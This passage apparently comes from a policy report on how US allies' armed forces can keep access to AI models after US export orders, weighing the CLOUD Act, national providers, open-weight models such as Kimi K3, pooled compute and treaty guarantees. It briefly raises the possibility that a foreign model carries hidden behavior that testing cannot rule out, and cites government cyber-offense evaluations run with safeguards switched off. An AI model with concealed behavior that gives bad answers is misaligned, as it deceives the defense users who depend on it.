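The CLOUD Act of 2018 settled that an American company must produce data in its "possession, custody, or control" if a US court issues a valid warrant or order, even if the data is stored in another country. Richardson and colleagues note that China has comparable laws for its own companies.

The Act is mainly a tool for criminal investigations. In some cases, a provider can ask a judge to cancel an order that conflicts with another country's law. Britain and Australia have agreements with the United States that let investigators on each side send orders directly to the other's companies.

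In June 2025 a French Senate inquiry asked Anton Carniaux, the legal director of Microsoft France, whether he could guarantee that French data would never go to US authorities without France's consent. He said under oath that he couldn't, but that no such transfer had ever happened.

Encryption helps more against the CLOUD Act than against the other two legal routes, because the Act doesn't require a provider to decrypt data it has no key for. If BWI runs Google's software in its own data centers and holds the keys, Google has almost nothing to hand over. Amazon's position in Australia is less clear, because a US court might decide that the parent company controls what its subsidiary stores, but an agency that held its own keys would still be fairly safe.

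The CLOUD Act is probably a smaller danger to an allied military than an export order, because a leak of encrypted data does little damage, while losing access to a model or updates can stop the work that depends on them.

### National providers

An ally can avoid some of these orders by renting from a company in its own country. France's armed forces ministry has an agreement with the French developer Mistral to run Mistral's models on French infrastructure. The British government has a £500 million fund for domestic AI developers. RUSI reports that a group including the defense companies BAE Systems and Babcock plans a "fully sovereign" frontier model.

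Britain's fund is too small for that ambition. Woodward and Rogoyski put the cost of a cluster of 100,000 accelerators at $3 billion to $5 billion. At that price, the whole fund of roughly $650 million would buy between 13,000 and 22,000 accelerators. That is enough for the example command, which needs 8,000 in wartime, but not enough to keep up with developers that train on several hundred thousand. Britain would have good hardware for running models but probably wouldn't own one of the best models.

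A national provider would still buy American-designed chips, but chips already installed keep working after an export order. The country therefore has years to look for a replacement, rather than the hours that customers had with Fable. Woodward and Rogoyski cite an index of national AI programs which concludes that building domestic data centers mostly moves a country's dependence from one layer of American technology to another. That conclusion understates the benefit of the extra time for a military.

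### Open models on owned machines

The developer of an open-weight model, whose weights are published, can't withdraw a copy that a customer already has. CEPA, a Washington institute that studies transatlantic policy, sees this as part of why Chinese models appeal to European and Asian customers after the Fable ban.

The best-known example is Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026. It has 2.8 trillion weights. If engineers compressed each weight to 4 bits, the model would take up about 1.4 terabytes, which would fit in the memory of 18 Nvidia H100s. One copy might need 32 H100s to leave room for users' questions. At the earlier price of $14,000 a year for each accelerator, a copy would cost about $450,000 a year. The 1,000 accelerators that the example command uses in peacetime could run about 30 copies.

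British and American government testers measured how much cybersecurity capability a user would give up by choosing Kimi K3, an open model, over the best closed models. When asked to exploit 41 recent flaws in a piece of browser software, the best closed models achieved the most serious result, running any code they chose, on about 20 of the flaws. Kimi K3 never did. In a simulated attack on a company network, Kimi K3 finished one attempt in ten, while the strongest closed models finished six or seven in ten. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so an ordinary paying customer would see a smaller gap. In October, Epoch AI estimated that open models were six to seven months behind closed ones on cyber tasks.

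That lag matters a lot to a team defending a network against an attacker who has the newest model, but much less for translating documents or sorting reports, which older models already do well.

A military also has to decide whether it trusts a Chinese model. Testers can look for hidden behavior but can't prove there is none. A model behind an air gap can't send data out, but it could still give bad answers. Open models from American or European developers raise less suspicion but are usually even less capable.

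Governments could also cut off the supply of new open models. Groups of technology companies objected after reports in July that the United States was considering limits on Chinese models, and China could stop its developers from publishing future versions. Woodward and Rogoyski advise keeping lawfully obtained weights, and the machines to run them, instead of relying on a download site. For an ally that did this, the worst case would be that its model stopped improving.

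### Pooled capacity

Several allies could share machines that none could afford alone. Suppose eight countries each need 1,000 accelerators in peacetime and 8,000 in a war. Separately, they would have to own 64,000. If they expect no more than two of them to be at war at once, they can share a smaller pool:

**(2 × 8,000) + (6 × 1,000) = 22,000 accelerators**

At $14,000 each, the pool would cost $308 million a year instead of $896 million. If its sites were spread over several countries, it could also survive attacks like those on Amazon's data centers in the Gulf better than one country's machines could.

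The saving from pooling disappears if all eight allies are fighting at once, which is the kind of war alliances exist for. Each would then get 2,750 accelerators, about a third of what it needs. The allies would have to agree in advance on who gets priority, and the country hosting a site could still seize it. Some secrets can't be shared even with allies, so part of the work could never go into the pool.

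The European Union plans to build four or five AI "gigafactories" with about 100,000 processors each, the largest pooled effort among US allies. The sites are mainly meant for civilian developers, so a defense ministry would still have to arrange reserved machines and secure halls.

### Guarantees from Washington

A treaty guarantee would reduce an ally's capability the least, because the ally could keep using the best American models. The United States could promise to exempt named defense ministries from export orders on AI, or at least to give them enough notice to switch models.

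A rule that the Biden administration published in January 2025 is a partial precedent. It gave 18 close allies easier access to advanced chips and AI models than other countries had. The Trump administration withdrew it four months later, before most of it took effect. A ratified treaty would be harder to drop, but the United States would almost certainly insist on an exception for urgent threats to its security, the same grounds it gave for the Fable order.

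Woodward and Rogoyski compare the problem to satellite navigation. The United States promised its allies access to GPS but kept the ability to deny it in a crisis, and Europe spent billions of euros on its own system, Galileo. Guarantees of access can also come with conditions. The United Arab Emirates accepted limits on its cooperation with China in return for American AI technology.

The United States has reasons to keep its promises to allies, since its AI companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and each sudden cutoff gives foreign customers a reason to leave. Those reasons did not prevent the June order, so an ally should ask for more than a promise. The most useful concession would be a license to install a leading model on the ally's own air-gapped machines and to keep running it if relations break down. Germany and NATO already have contracts for the kind of system that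 could host such a model.
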